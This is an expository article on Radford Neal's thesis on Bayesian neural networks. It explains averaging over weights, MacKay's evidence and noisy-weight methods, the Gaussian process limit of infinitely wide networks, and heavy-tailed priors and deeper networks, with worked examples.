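# Radford Neal's 1995 thesis on Bayesian neural networks and its influence on uncertainty estimation in deep learning

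## Before 1995: learning weights and the case for averaging over them

Radford Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994) is a doctoral thesis in computer science from the University of Toronto. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training usually means searching for one good setting of them. Neal instead assigned probabilities to the possible settings and made predictions by averaging over all those that remained plausible given the data. The more those settings disagree about a prediction, the less certain it is. This approach is Bayesian because it starts with a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before seeing any data, then updates it using Bayes' rule. Several researchers had applied it to neural networks around 1990. Neal applied it to far larger networks than most people thought small data sets could support,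 and research on uncertainty in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) still draws on his results.

### A network and its probabilities

Most of the theory concerns networks with a single layer of "hidden units" between input and output. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and H hidden units, the output is

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) = tanh(aⱼ + Σᵢ uᵢⱼ xᵢ).

Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant aⱼ (its bias), and passes the total through tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a bias of its own. H is the number of hidden units, or the network's width, and w stands for all the weights and biases together. Even a network with 128 inputs and four hidden units has 521 weights and biases.

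To fit such a network to data D, a set of inputs with known targets y, one needs a statement of how targets scatter around the output. The usual assumption for numerical targets is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability of the observed targets, regarded as a function of the weights, is the likelihood:

L(w) ∝ exp(−Σₙ (yₙ − f(xₙ))² / 2σ²).

Maximizing it is the same as minimizing the squared error. Backpropagation, the method that made neural networks popular in the 1980s, computes the slope of that error with respect to every weight, so a program can adjust the weights step by step to reduce the error.

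A Bayesian adds a prior P(w), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data; a common choice gives each weight an independent Gaussian centered on zero. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood to give the posterior, P(w | D) ∝ P(w) L(w). For a new input x*, the predictive distribution averages over it:

P(y* | x*, D) = ∫ P(y* | x*, w) P(w | D) dw.

No weight vector wins in this formula. Each one contributes in proportion to its posterior probability.

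### Two heads in two tosses

The thesis uses a coin example to argue for averaging. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias twice and sees two heads. If p is the probability of heads, the likelihood is p², which is largest at p = 1, so maximum likelihood predicts heads on the next toss with certainty. With a uniform prior, every value of p is equally plausible before the tosses, and the posterior density after them is 3p². Averaging p over this posterior gives the predictive probability of heads, which is the integral of p × 3p² from 0 to 1, or 3/4.

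The gap matters to anyone who has to act on the prediction. Suppose a wrong guess costs four times what a right guess earns. Betting on heads is then worthwhile only if the probability of heads is above 0.8, so someone who trusts maximum likelihood would bet and someone who averages would not. The 3/4 depends on the uniform prior, and someone who had inspected the coin and thought it nearly fair would end up close to 1/2. People can argue sensibly about the prior for a coin because they know what p means. A weight deep inside a network has no such plain meaning, so choosing a prior is one of the main difficulties in averaging over a network's weights.

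The coin example also shows the difference between two kinds of uncertainty that later writers call aleatoric and epistemic. The predictive probability of heads is 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for an untossed coin under the uniform prior. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric because more tosses can't reduce it, while much of the uncertainty about the untossed coin is epistemic because a few dozen tosses would reveal its bias. For a network with Gaussian noise of known size, the variance of the prediction is the sum of an aleatoric term, σ², and an epistemic term, the variance of f(x*) across the posterior. Only the epistemic term shrinks as data accumulate, and it is absent when a network is trained to a single weight vector.

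### Overfitting and the size of a network

A flexible network can overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in its training data and predicts new cases badly. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1993), Neal attributed this to the search for a single "optimal" weight vector. He argued that averaging the outputs of many plausible networks avoids overfitting without setting data aside for validation.

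The standard remedy was weight decay, which adds to the training error a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, up to a constant, so weight decay finds the peak of the posterior. But it still returns only one weight vector, and someone has to choose the strength of the penalty.

The other remedy was to keep the network small. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, gave theoretical support for this in classifiers built from units that output only +1 or −1. Suppose a network has W weights and N units, and ε is the highest acceptable error rate on future examples. If the network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) training examples, its future error rate is almost certainly below ε. They also showed that, for networks with one hidden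 layer, any learning method that uses fewer than about W/ε examples will fail on some problems that the network could in principle have solved. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was an overestimate and suspected that the logarithm might be unnecessary too. Dropping both gives a rule of thumb of W/ε examples, which for 90% accuracy is ten per weight, or more than 5,000 for 521 weights.

The negative half of this result concerns only the least favorable problem. The problems people meet in practice may be much easier, so a learner whose prior suits them could still do well. Neal objected to the principle of limiting a model's complexity to suit the amount of data. A prior represents what one believes before seeing the data, and having collected only fifty cases is no reason to believe that the true relationship is simple. If one thinks it is complicated, the model should be complicated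 whatever the size of the data set, and averaging over the weights should prevent overfitting. Neal tested whether it does so in practice later in the thesis.

### MacKay's evidence

When Neal began, the most developed Bayesian treatment was David MacKay's. MacKay, then a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, set it out at length in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), and his shorter *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* explains the reasoning most clearly. He first trained the network in the ordinary way to find a peak of the posterior, w_MP. He then approximated the posterior around that peak with a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of A, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The more steeply the posterior falls away from the peak, the better the data have determined the weights. If g is the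 gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, the variance of a prediction is roughly σ² + gᵀA⁻¹g, which gives an error bar.

The Gaussian also yields what MacKay called the evidence, the probability of the data under a model after averaging over the prior for its weights. For a model with one weight, the evidence is about the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor", the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior allows a weight between −5 and 5, and the data narrow it to a range of 0.1, the Occam factor is 1/100. Adding that weight then raises the evidence only if it makes the data more than 100 times as probable. The evidence therefore penalizes complicated models for their flexibility without a separate penalty term.

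The same calculation sets the strength of weight decay, written α, and the noise level. These are hyperparameters, quantities that control the prior or the noise. MacKay chose the values with the highest evidence, which satisfy

α = γ / Σw² and σ² = Σ(residual²) / (N − γ),

where N is here the number of training targets and γ is the effective number of parameters. It is a sum of terms λ/(λ + α), one for each direction in weight space, with λ measuring how sharply the data constrain that direction. A well-determined direction counts as nearly 1 and an undetermined one as nearly 0. A network with hundreds of weights may therefore have only a few dozen effective parameters.

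MacKay tested the evidence on a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on one interpolation problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not predict best, while the evidence, computed from the training data alone, correlated very well with test error. The correlation became much poorer when MacKay forced all the weights to decay at the same rate. He saw this as a useful sign that the prior was badly matched to the problem, and conceded that no theory yet linked evidence to performance on new data. For MacKay, the evidence could identify the best number of hidden units for a given data set, which is close to the practice Neal wanted to abandon.

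Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991), had developed similar approximations and used them to prune insignificant weights, put error bars on predictions and handle missing inputs. Most of their methods added little computation to ordinary training. They integrated over the decay rates, which is more properly Bayesian than using the most probable values, as MacKay did.

### Noisy weights in Toronto

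Neal's department produced a different approximation. Neal was a doctoral student in the group of Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp started from data compression. A sender and a receiver both know the inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender transmits a network's weights followed by its errors, and the receiver uses both to reconstruct the outputs. The best network is the one that minimizes the total length of the message.

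Sending precise weights takes many bits, so Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a Gaussian distribution Q, with its own mean and variance, instead of a single value. The sender uses random bits to draw a value w from Q and encodes it under an agreed prior P, with a code of length −log P(w). Once the receiver has the correct outputs, it can rerun the training procedure, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. The receiver therefore gets those bits too, and their length, −log Q(w), is subtracted from the length of the code. The net length for a weight averages ∫ Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w)) dw, which is zero when Q equals P, so a weight adds nothing if the data carry no information about it. Training adjusts all the means and variances to minimize the total net length plus the expected error. If the prior were fixed and Q could take any shape, the Q that minimized this sum would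 be the exact posterior. Statisticians now call the general method variational inference.

In the paper's one small experiment, a network with four hidden units and 521 weights learned from 105 training cases to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. On 420 test cases, with error scaled so that always guessing the mean scores 1.0, an unpenalized network scored 0.967, ordinary weight decay 0.317, and noisy weights 0.286. The gain over weight decay is modest, and a plain linear regression scored 0.291 when Hinton and van Camp tuned its penalty on the test data. They also had to introduce the penalty on the noisy weights gradually. When they applied it in full from the start, all the weights became equal and the network just predicted the mean. That solution achieved the lowest training objective they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle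 or for their way of applying it.

### What Neal set out to do

MacKay's Gaussian is centered on one peak of the posterior and includes correlations between weights. Hinton and van Camp's ignores those correlations but is adjusted during training. Both assume that the posterior has a single smooth peak, and Neal gave two reasons for doubting this in large networks.

One problem with a Gaussian approximation is that the posterior has many separate peaks. Some are equivalent, because renumbering the hidden units doesn't change the network's function, so any one of them is enough for prediction. But others correspond to different explanations of the data, and a Gaussian centered on one peak leaves out the others, along with the uncertainty about which explanation is right.

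The other argument concerns the output weights vⱼ. In a wide network each hidden unit contributes only a little, so the data determine its output weight poorly. The uncertainty in that weight is large relative to its size, and zero is often a plausible value. The weights feeding into unit j matter a good deal when vⱼ is large but hardly affect the output when it is near zero, where they can take almost any value. The plausible region is therefore broad near vⱼ = 0 and narrow where vⱼ is large, a shape that no Gaussian has. More hidden units make this worse, so the Gaussian approximation is least safe for the wide networks Neal wanted to use. The argument does not show how much the approximation harms predictions, and researchers have since proved more about when Gaussian approximations hold.

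Neal instead drew samples from the posterior itself. His *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (1992) showed that this was feasible with a technique from physics, now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Given enough computing time, the samples approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as one likes. Sampling was slow, but Hinton and van Camp, who thanked both Neal and MacKay for discussions, acknowledged that it needs no "unrealistically simple assumptions" about the posterior's shape.

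By 1994 Neal had organized the subject around two problems. The first is choosing a prior. The prior is a distribution over weights, but people's prior knowledge is about functions, such as that the relationship is smooth or that some inputs probably do not matter. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 on every weight has no obvious connection to such beliefs. Neal approached this problem by asking what priors over weights imply as the network's width goes to infinity. The second problem is computing the integral over the posterior. A grid with only ten points per weight would need 10⁵²¹ evaluations for the peptide network, which rules out direct numerical integration.

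Neal's work on sampling came first, in the April 1992 report and the 1993 conference paper. *Priors for Infinite Networks*, a report of March 1994, examined what priors mean. According to Neal's publication page, chapter 3 of the thesis derives from the two works on sampling and chapter 2 from the 1994 report. The thesis is 195 pages long and is dated 25 October 1994, but the university conferred the degree in March 1995, so citations give either year. Springer published a revised version with new material as number 118 in its Lecture Notes in Statistics, and its catalog gives the book's publication date as 9 August 1996. Neal also released the programs free of charge so that other researchers could run the methods on their own data.

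## 1994: what a Gaussian prior over weights means in an infinitely wide network

A prior on a network's weights is also a prior on the functions it computes. If the weights are drawn at random, the curve of output against input is one sample from that prior on functions. The distribution of these curves is hard to describe for a network with two or three hidden units, but Neal found that it converges to a Gaussian process as the width H goes to infinity, provided that the prior on the output weights narrows at the right rate. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

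Neal (1994) saw the existence of a limit as a further reason not to keep networks small, because the prior over functions converges as units are added. Le Roux and Bengio (2007), in *Continuous Neural Networks*, called Neal's work a counterexample to the belief, which they said was still widespread, that very large networks must overfit. The limit means only that extra width does no harm, not that the prior is a good one for a given problem.

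### Adding up the hidden units

The output is again f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x). All the weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero. The standard deviation is σ_b for the output bias b, σ_v for each output weight vⱼ, σ_u for the weights into the hidden units, and σ_a for the hidden units' biases.

For a fixed input x, hidden unit j contributes vⱼ hⱼ(x) to the output. These contributions are independent because no two units share a weight, and they have the same distribution because every unit has the same prior. Each has mean zero, since vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of hⱼ(x). Each has variance σ_v² V(x), where V(x) is the average of hⱼ(x)² over the prior, which is finite because tanh is bounded. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the H contributions has variance H σ_v² V(x). By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian when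 H is large, whatever the distribution of a single contribution.

That leaves the width of the Gaussian. Take units whose output is always −1 or +1, so that V(x) = 1. If σ_v stays at 1 as the network grows, the contributions have a total standard deviation of 10 with 100 units and 100 with 10,000, and there is no limit. If σ_v shrinks as 1/H, the total vanishes and every function becomes a flat line at height b. The one power of H that avoids both outcomes is

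σ_v = ω_v H^(−1/2),

with ω_v fixed. The output at x then tends to a Gaussian with variance σ_b² + ω_v² V(x). The incoming weights need no such adjustment, because each hidden unit has the same number of inputs however many other units there are.

The weight-decay penalty on the output weights is proportional to 1/σ_v², so it must double when the width doubles, while the penalty on the incoming weights stays the same. A single decay rate for all the weights, the setting that spoiled MacKay's test of the evidence, cannot follow this rule. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the scaling is consistent with how most practitioners choose random starting weights before ordinary training.

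The argument depends very little on the weights being Gaussian. It holds if the hidden units have bounded output, their incoming weights and biases are independent and identically distributed from one unit to the next, and the output weights are independent with mean zero and finite variance. Output weights of +ω_v/√H or −ω_v/√H with equal probability would lead to the same limit. Bounded output isn't necessary either. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, noted that each unit's contribution also has finite variance for other common types of hidden unit when the incoming weights are Gaussian. Finite variance is essential, and output weights with tails heavy enough to violate it lead to different limits.

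### From one input to a function

A Gaussian distribution at each input separately reveals nothing about the shape of the function. For that one has to look at two inputs, x and x′, together. The same hidden units contribute to both outputs, so f(x) and f(x′) are usually correlated. The pair of contributions from unit j, vⱼ hⱼ(x) and vⱼ hⱼ(x′), is independent of the pairs from other units and has the same distribution, so the multivariate version of the central limit theorem makes f(x) and f(x′) jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is

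Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = σ_b² + ω_v² C(x, x′), where C(x, x′) = E[hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′)].

The σ_b² comes from the bias, which both outputs share. Products involving two different units drop out because their output weights are independent with mean zero. This leaves C(x, x′), the average product of a single unit's values at the two inputs. The same reasoning covers any finite number of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. The covariance of the two outputs, as a function of x and x′, is the process's covariance function, or kernel. The type of hidden unit and the prior on its incoming weights affect the limit only through C.

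Step units, which output −1 or +1 according to the sign of a + ux, illustrate the theorem. In a network with one step unit and no output bias, f(1) equals −f(0) if the step falls between the two inputs and f(0) otherwise. A scatter plot of f(1) against f(0) for many random networks therefore forms an X. The two outputs are not jointly Gaussian, although each alone is already exactly Gaussian, because flipping the sign of a zero-mean Gaussian weight leaves its distribution unchanged.

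Suppose that each unit's step has a one in four chance of falling between 0 and 1. With ten units, there is a 5.6% chance that none does, which would make f(0) and f(1) identical. With 100 units, that chance is about 3 in ten trillion, and the scatter plot of f(0) against f(1) forms the ellipse typical of two correlated Gaussians.

### One observation, worked through

A network with the same step units, a single input, and σ_b, ω_v, σ_a and σ_u all equal to 1 shows what this prior does with data. A unit's values at x and x′ multiply to +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so C(x, x′) is 1 minus twice the probability that they differ.

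A little geometry gives that probability. The unit's output depends on the sign of a·1 + u·x, which is to say on which side of a certain line through the origin the point (1, x) lies. The line is perpendicular to (a, u). Because a and u are independent Gaussians of equal size, every direction for the line is equally likely, and it separates (1, x) from (1, x′) with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two points as seen from the origin. Hence

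C(x, x′) = 1 − 2θ/π.

For inputs 0 and 1, the points are (1, 0) and (1, 1). They are 45 degrees apart, so the line separates them one time in four and C(0, 1) = 1/2. For inputs 0 and 3, the angle is about 71.6 degrees and C(0, 3) ≈ 0.205. At a single input C is 1, so the prior variance is 1 + 1 = 2 everywhere. The covariance of f(0) with f(1) is 1.5, and with f(3) it is about 1.205. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) gives a closed formula for a smooth S-shaped unit, which approaches the same values as the incoming weights become very large.

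Suppose someone now observes f(0) = 1, without noise. The standard rule for jointly Gaussian quantities gives the prediction at any other input:

mean = Cov(f(0), f(x)) / 2 × 1, variance = 2 − Cov(f(0), f(x))² / 2.

| Input x | Covariance with f(0) | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.205 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

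The variance is zero at the observed point and grows with distance from it, while the mean drifts back toward the prior mean of zero. This happens without any added rule, because many different functions pass through the observed point and spread apart away from it. All of this variance is epistemic. If the targets were noisy, one would add the noise variance to the 2 in each denominator and to the predicted variance of a new target.

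Even at very distant inputs, the variance rises only to 1.5, below the prior value of 2, because the observation also gives information about the bias. Before the observation, the bias and the hidden units' total each had variance 1 at x = 0, so the observed value is attributed equally to both. The expected bias therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, and its variance falls to 0.5. Far from x = 0, the hidden units' total is independent of its value at 0 and has variance 1, so the output has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

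The error bars in this example have limited reliability because the variance does not depend on the observed value. If the observer then measures f(1), the variance at x = 3 falls from 1.27 to 0.54, whether the result is close to the predicted 0.75 or far from it. With fixed prior scales, a surprising result moves the mean but never widens the error bars. To address this, Neal treated the prior scales as unknown hyperparameters, so that surprising data can change them.

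This prior also measures the distance between inputs as an angle rather than as their difference. A noiseless observation at x = 100 leaves a variance of only 0.011 at x = 1,000, whereas an observation at x = 0 leaves a variance of 0.875 one unit away. About 94% of the steps fall between −10 and 10, so nearly every function under this prior is flat far from the origin. Rasmussen and Williams described the same flattening in functions drawn with smooth units. The narrow error bar at 1,000 comes from this assumption, not from nearby data. Anyone using the prior should therefore center and scale the inputs to lie where the functions vary.

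### Rough functions and smooth ones

The behavior of C at neighboring inputs determines the texture of the functions. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, which leaves

E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] = ω_v² E[(hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′))²].

With step units, the squared difference on the right is 4 if the unit's step falls between x and x′ and 0 otherwise, and the chance of a step in a small gap is proportional to the gap's width. In the worked example, the mean squared change near x = 0 is about 1.27 times the gap. The typical (root-mean-square) change is therefore 0.11 over a gap of 0.01 and 0.011 over a gap of 0.0001. Shrinking the gap a hundredfold reduces the change only tenfold, so the typical slope rises from 11 to 113, and it grows without limit as the gap closes. A unit with one input steps only once, so no unit contributes to the changes over two separate intervals, and those changes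 are independent. These are the properties of Brownian motion, the random path of a particle struck by molecules, which is continuous but has no slope at any point.

With tanh units, every unit changes a little over a small gap, by roughly its slope times the gap, so the mean squared change is proportional to the square of the gap. With all the prior scales at 1, the typical change near x = 0 is 0.68 times the gap, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.0001. The slope settles to a definite value as the gap shrinks, and the function is smooth. Neal summarizes the difference in terms of the correlation between the outputs at two nearby inputs, which falls below 1 in proportion to the distance between the inputs for step units and to the square of that distance for smooth ones.

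At a large enough scale, however, a tanh unit with large incoming weights looks like a step. If σ_u and σ_a are both large, the functions are smooth over distances shorter than about 1/σ_u and look Brownian over longer ones. Neal's talk included samples from networks of 1,000 hidden units, where raising σ_u from 1 to 5 made the functions visibly "wigglier".

This dependence on scale makes possible an intermediate class, the fractional Brownian functions. Suppose each tanh unit draws its own scale s and then draws its incoming weights and bias with standard deviation s. Over a small gap d, the mean squared change in a unit is roughly s·d² if s is below 1/d, where the unit still looks smooth, and roughly d if s is above 1/d, where it looks like a step. Suppose also that the probability density of s falls off as s^(−η) for large s, with η between 1 and 2. Averaging over s gives a mean squared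 change proportional to d^η. For η = 1.5, a gap a hundred times narrower reduces the typical change about 32 times, compared with ten times for Brownian functions and a hundred for smooth ones. The functions still have no well-defined slope, but neighboring changes tend to have the same sign, so they look less jagged. The central limit theorem still applies because every unit draws its scale from the same distribution.

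So choosing the shape of the hidden units and the spread of their incoming weights expresses a belief about whether the true relationship is smooth or rough.

Later work has filled in the parts that Neal only sketched. For step units with Gaussian incoming weights, he used the approximation A − B|x − x′|, valid for nearby inputs. Le Roux and Bengio showed that this form is exact over the whole region containing the data if the prior on the steps' directions and offsets is uniform. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) proved the split between rough and smooth functions for infinitely wide networks with inputs on a sphere. One layer of step units gives functions with fractal graphs, while tanh and logistic units give functions with continuous slopes. When the inputs lie on a circle, the fractal graph has dimension 3/2, the same as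 a Brownian path, whereas an ordinary curve has dimension 1.

### How wide is wide enough

The central limit theorem concerns finite sets of inputs, but a function has infinitely many. Matthews and colleagues observed that Neal did not address this issue in his original work, and that agreement at every finite set of inputs does not settle whether functions are continuous or differentiable. With step units, for example, the function at any finite width is flat between jumps, while the Brownian functions of the limit have no jumps. With 10,000 units, an interval of length 0.001 near x = 0 contains only about three jumps, so at that scale the function no longer resembles Brownian motion. This hardly matters for someone who wants predictions at a few hundred test points, because the predictions only require agreement at those points and the training inputs.

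The rate of convergence matters more in practice, since real networks are finite. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) surveys the known rates and adds one. It measures the root-mean-square gap between the outputs of a random network and those of its Gaussian process when the two are paired as closely as possible. At a fixed set of inputs, this gap is at most C/√H for a broad class of hidden units that includes tanh, where the constant C depends on the inputs. For polynomial hidden units, the paper's new analysis shows that C grows no faster than √n for n inputs, which makes the bound about √(n/H). This bound is informative only when the network has more hidden units than there are inputs to compare.

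Bounds that cover a whole function at once are harder to prove. Wiederhold and colleagues proved a rate of H^(−1/2) for the largest gap anywhere in a closed, bounded region, but only for polynomial units. For general smooth units with inputs in a ball, they cite a rate of H^(−1/8) from earlier work, under a stricter measure that also compares derivatives. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 and 0.32 at 10,000 units. Both are upper bounds, and actual networks may be much closer to the limit. The new analysis doesn't cover step units, because its assumptions rule out jumps.

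### Lost features and separate outputs

Neal found two consequences of the Gaussian limit disappointing. One is that each hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible. With 10,000 units and ω_v = 1, each output weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the largest is likely to be only about 0.04. The units' combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 1. Observing data changes each unit's expected contribution very little. In the worked example, observing f(0) = 1 raises the expected total from the hidden units at x = 0 from 0 to 0.5. That is an average of 0.00005 per unit, or one two-hundredth of the prior standard deviation of a single contribution.

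Neural networks had appealed to researchers partly because they hoped training would turn hidden units into detectors of hidden features, properties of the input that nobody had specified but that help to explain the data. In the Gaussian limit, no individual unit can detect such a feature. The network instead fits the data through tiny adjustments to an enormous number of random units.

The other disappointment is that, under this prior, training an infinite network on two related quantities together gives the same predictions as training on each alone, if the hyperparameters are fixed. This happens even though both outputs use the same hidden units, with weights vⱼ for one and wⱼ for the other. Because vⱼ and wⱼ are independent with mean zero, the covariance between the two outputs is zero at every pair of inputs. The outputs of the infinite network are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance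 makes them independent. In a small network of step units, both outputs jump at the same places, so a jump in one shows where the other jumps. Giving vⱼ and wⱼ a correlation would correlate the outputs of the infinite network, but a Gaussian process cannot represent any dependence beyond this covariance.

Neal also saw that inference might then need no network at all. When the targets have Gaussian noise of variance σ², the likelihood depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, and the limit describes those outputs jointly with the output at a new input. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the training inputs, k the vector of their covariances with the new input, κ the prior variance there, and y the vector of observed targets. The prediction for the function at the new input is

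mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y, variance = κ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k,

which is the rule from the worked example extended to many noisy observations. It averages over every setting of infinitely many weights, with no sampling and no search for a peak. In Neal's words from 2022, "no actual network needed!"

The formula is usable only if one can compute the covariance function, and in 1994 Neal had not worked it out for particular networks. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks* (1996), therefore called the argument an existence proof, and supplied formulas for some cases. If a Gaussian process could do everything an infinite network could, the case for using networks was weaker than Neal had hoped. A prior that let some individual units keep a real effect in the limit would restore that case, and one way to build such a prior was to give the output weights infinite variance.

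## 1994: heavy-tailed priors, deeper networks and irrelevant inputs

If the output weights have finite variance, the central limit theorem applies and each hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible as the network widens, so Neal tried weights with infinite variance. With the right scaling, the prior over functions still converges as the network widens, but a few units keep large output weights and can act as detectors of hidden features.

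### Weights with heavy tails

A stable distribution keeps its shape when one adds independent copies of it. The symmetric ones have an index α, which lies above 0 and goes up to 2. If X₁ to X_H are independent draws with index α, then

(X₁ + … + X_H) / H^(1/α)

has the same distribution as a single draw. For α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian, and the divisor is the familiar √H. For α = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that the average of a thousand draws is as scattered as one draw. Whenever α is below 2, the density at large values v falls off as |v|^(−(α+1)), too slowly for the variance to be finite.

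The prior for the output weights need not itself be a stable distribution. A generalization of the central limit theorem covers any symmetric prior with tails of this form, such as Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom. If the prior's width shrinks as σ_v = ω_v H^(−1/α), the hidden units' total contribution at any one input tends to a stable distribution with index α as H grows. (σ_v is a width because the standard deviation is infinite.) With Cauchy weights and step units that output −1 or +1, the total is exactly Cauchy with width ω_v at every H.

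Some units stay important because the expected number of large weights does not shrink as the network grows. For Cauchy weights, the probability that a given weight exceeds w in size is about 2ω_v/(πwH) when H is large. Multiplying by the H units cancels H and gives an expected count of 2ω_v/(πw). With ω_v = 1, a network has on average 6.4 weights larger than 0.1 and 0.64 larger than 1, whether it has ten thousand units or ten million. For a general α, the expected count is proportional to w^(−α). Because many units each have a tiny chance of a large weight, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution. Counts in separate size ranges are independent, so the weight sizes form a Poisson process, and Neal noted that one could define the prior as such a process from the start.

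The contrast with Gaussian weights is stark when ω_v = 1 for both:

| Hidden units | Median size of largest weight, Gaussian | Median size of largest weight, Cauchy | Expected number above 0.1, Gaussian | Expected number above 0.1, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.92 | 0 (to many decimal places) | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0050 | 0.92 | 0 (to many decimal places) | 6.4 |

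With step units and Gaussian weights, a random function drawn from the prior of a very wide network is a jagged path with no visible jumps. With Cauchy weights, the path has many small steps and a few large jumps, each due to a single unit. If the data contained such a jump, the posterior under the Cauchy prior could attribute it mostly to one unit with a large weight, while the posterior under the Gaussian prior would spread it over thousands of units.

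The difference also appears in a scatter plot of f(1) against f(0). The points form an X for a single step unit and an ellipse for many units with Gaussian weights. Units that have the same value at both inputs move the point along one diagonal, and units that step between the inputs move it along the other. Under the Cauchy prior, the largest contribution in each of these two groups usually dominates the group's total, so extreme points still lie near the arms of the X in an infinite network.

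This picture assumes that the function's values at several inputs converge jointly. Neal argued for this from plots of simulated networks but did not prove it. Der and Lee proved it in *Beyond Gaussian Processes* (2005).

### Linking outputs without correlating them

Heavy-tailed priors can also help with the other drawback of the Gaussian limit, that a network learns nothing from predicting two quantities together, but not if each hidden unit's weights to the two outputs are independent. Suppose hidden unit j has independent Cauchy weights vⱼ to one output and wⱼ to the other, both with ω_v = 1. The expected number of units with |vⱼ| > 1 is 0.64, but the expected number with both |vⱼ| > 1 and |wⱼ| > 1 is H × (0.64/H)², or about 0.4/H. In a wide network, a unit that matters to one output almost never matters to the other, so the two functions are still independent in the limit.

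Neal's solution was to give each hidden unit one random scale, sⱼ, shared by all its output weights. The scale is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the weights vⱼ and wⱼ are drawn as independent Gaussians with standard deviation sⱼ. A unit with a large scale is then likely to have a large effect on both outputs, and the expected number of such units stays fixed as H grows. The signs of vⱼ and wⱼ are still independent, so if one output jumps at x = 2, the other probably jumps there too, possibly in the opposite direction.

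Someone predicting two related quantities might well believe this, for example if they think some threshold affects both in unknown directions. The heavy tail is essential, because if sⱼ had finite variance, the Gaussian limit would return and the outputs would again be independent.

With these priors, the simple formula for Gaussian process predictions no longer applies. In 2022 Neal said there was no feasible way to do inference directly with the limiting process, and added, "So actual networks might be useful after all!" *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) has since addressed that problem for networks with one hidden layer. The counting argument doesn't show whether real problems call for heavy-tailed weights. Only much later did researchers begin measuring the weights of trained networks to find out.

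### What extra layers do to a random function

In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer feeds the second, and only the second feeds the output. If both layers are very wide and all the weights have suitably scaled Gaussian priors, the total input to each second-layer unit is a Gaussian process in x. The output is also a Gaussian process, with a different covariance function.

The effect of depth on smoothness is clearest with step units. With one hidden layer, the correlation between the outputs at two nearby inputs a distance d apart falls short of 1 by an amount δ proportional to d. In a deeper network, those outputs become the totals entering the next layer's units, and the next layer's correlation depends on the probability that a total has different signs at the two inputs. That probability is again θ/π, where θ is now the angle whose cosine is the correlation, 1 − δ. For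 small δ, θ is about √(2δ), so the next layer's correlation falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to √δ, and therefore to √d.

Each additional hidden layer halves the exponent of d, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4. If the two inputs are a hundred times closer, the typical change in the output is 10 times smaller with one hidden layer, 3.2 times smaller with two and only 1.8 times smaller with three.

The correlation between outputs at nearby inputs falls quickly as layers are added. If the one-layer example is extended with all its scales equal to 1 and no biases after the first layer, the correlation between the outputs at inputs 0 and 0.00016 is 0.9999 with one hidden layer, 0.991 with two, 0.91 with three, 0.73 with four and 0.06 with ten. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the values at any two distinct inputs on this line are uncorrelated, and an observation at one point gives no information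 about any other, however close, so such a function could not be learned from data.

Di Lillo and colleagues have since studied the boundary of the region where a random network's output exceeds a chosen level. They proved that with step units, the boundary's fractal dimension rises with every added layer. With more regular units, such as tanh and logistic ones, the boundary's expected size can shrink to zero, stay constant or grow exponentially as layers are added, depending on a single easily computed number. Smooth units avoid the fractal roughness, but a very deep network can still produce functions that are nearly flat or highly variable.

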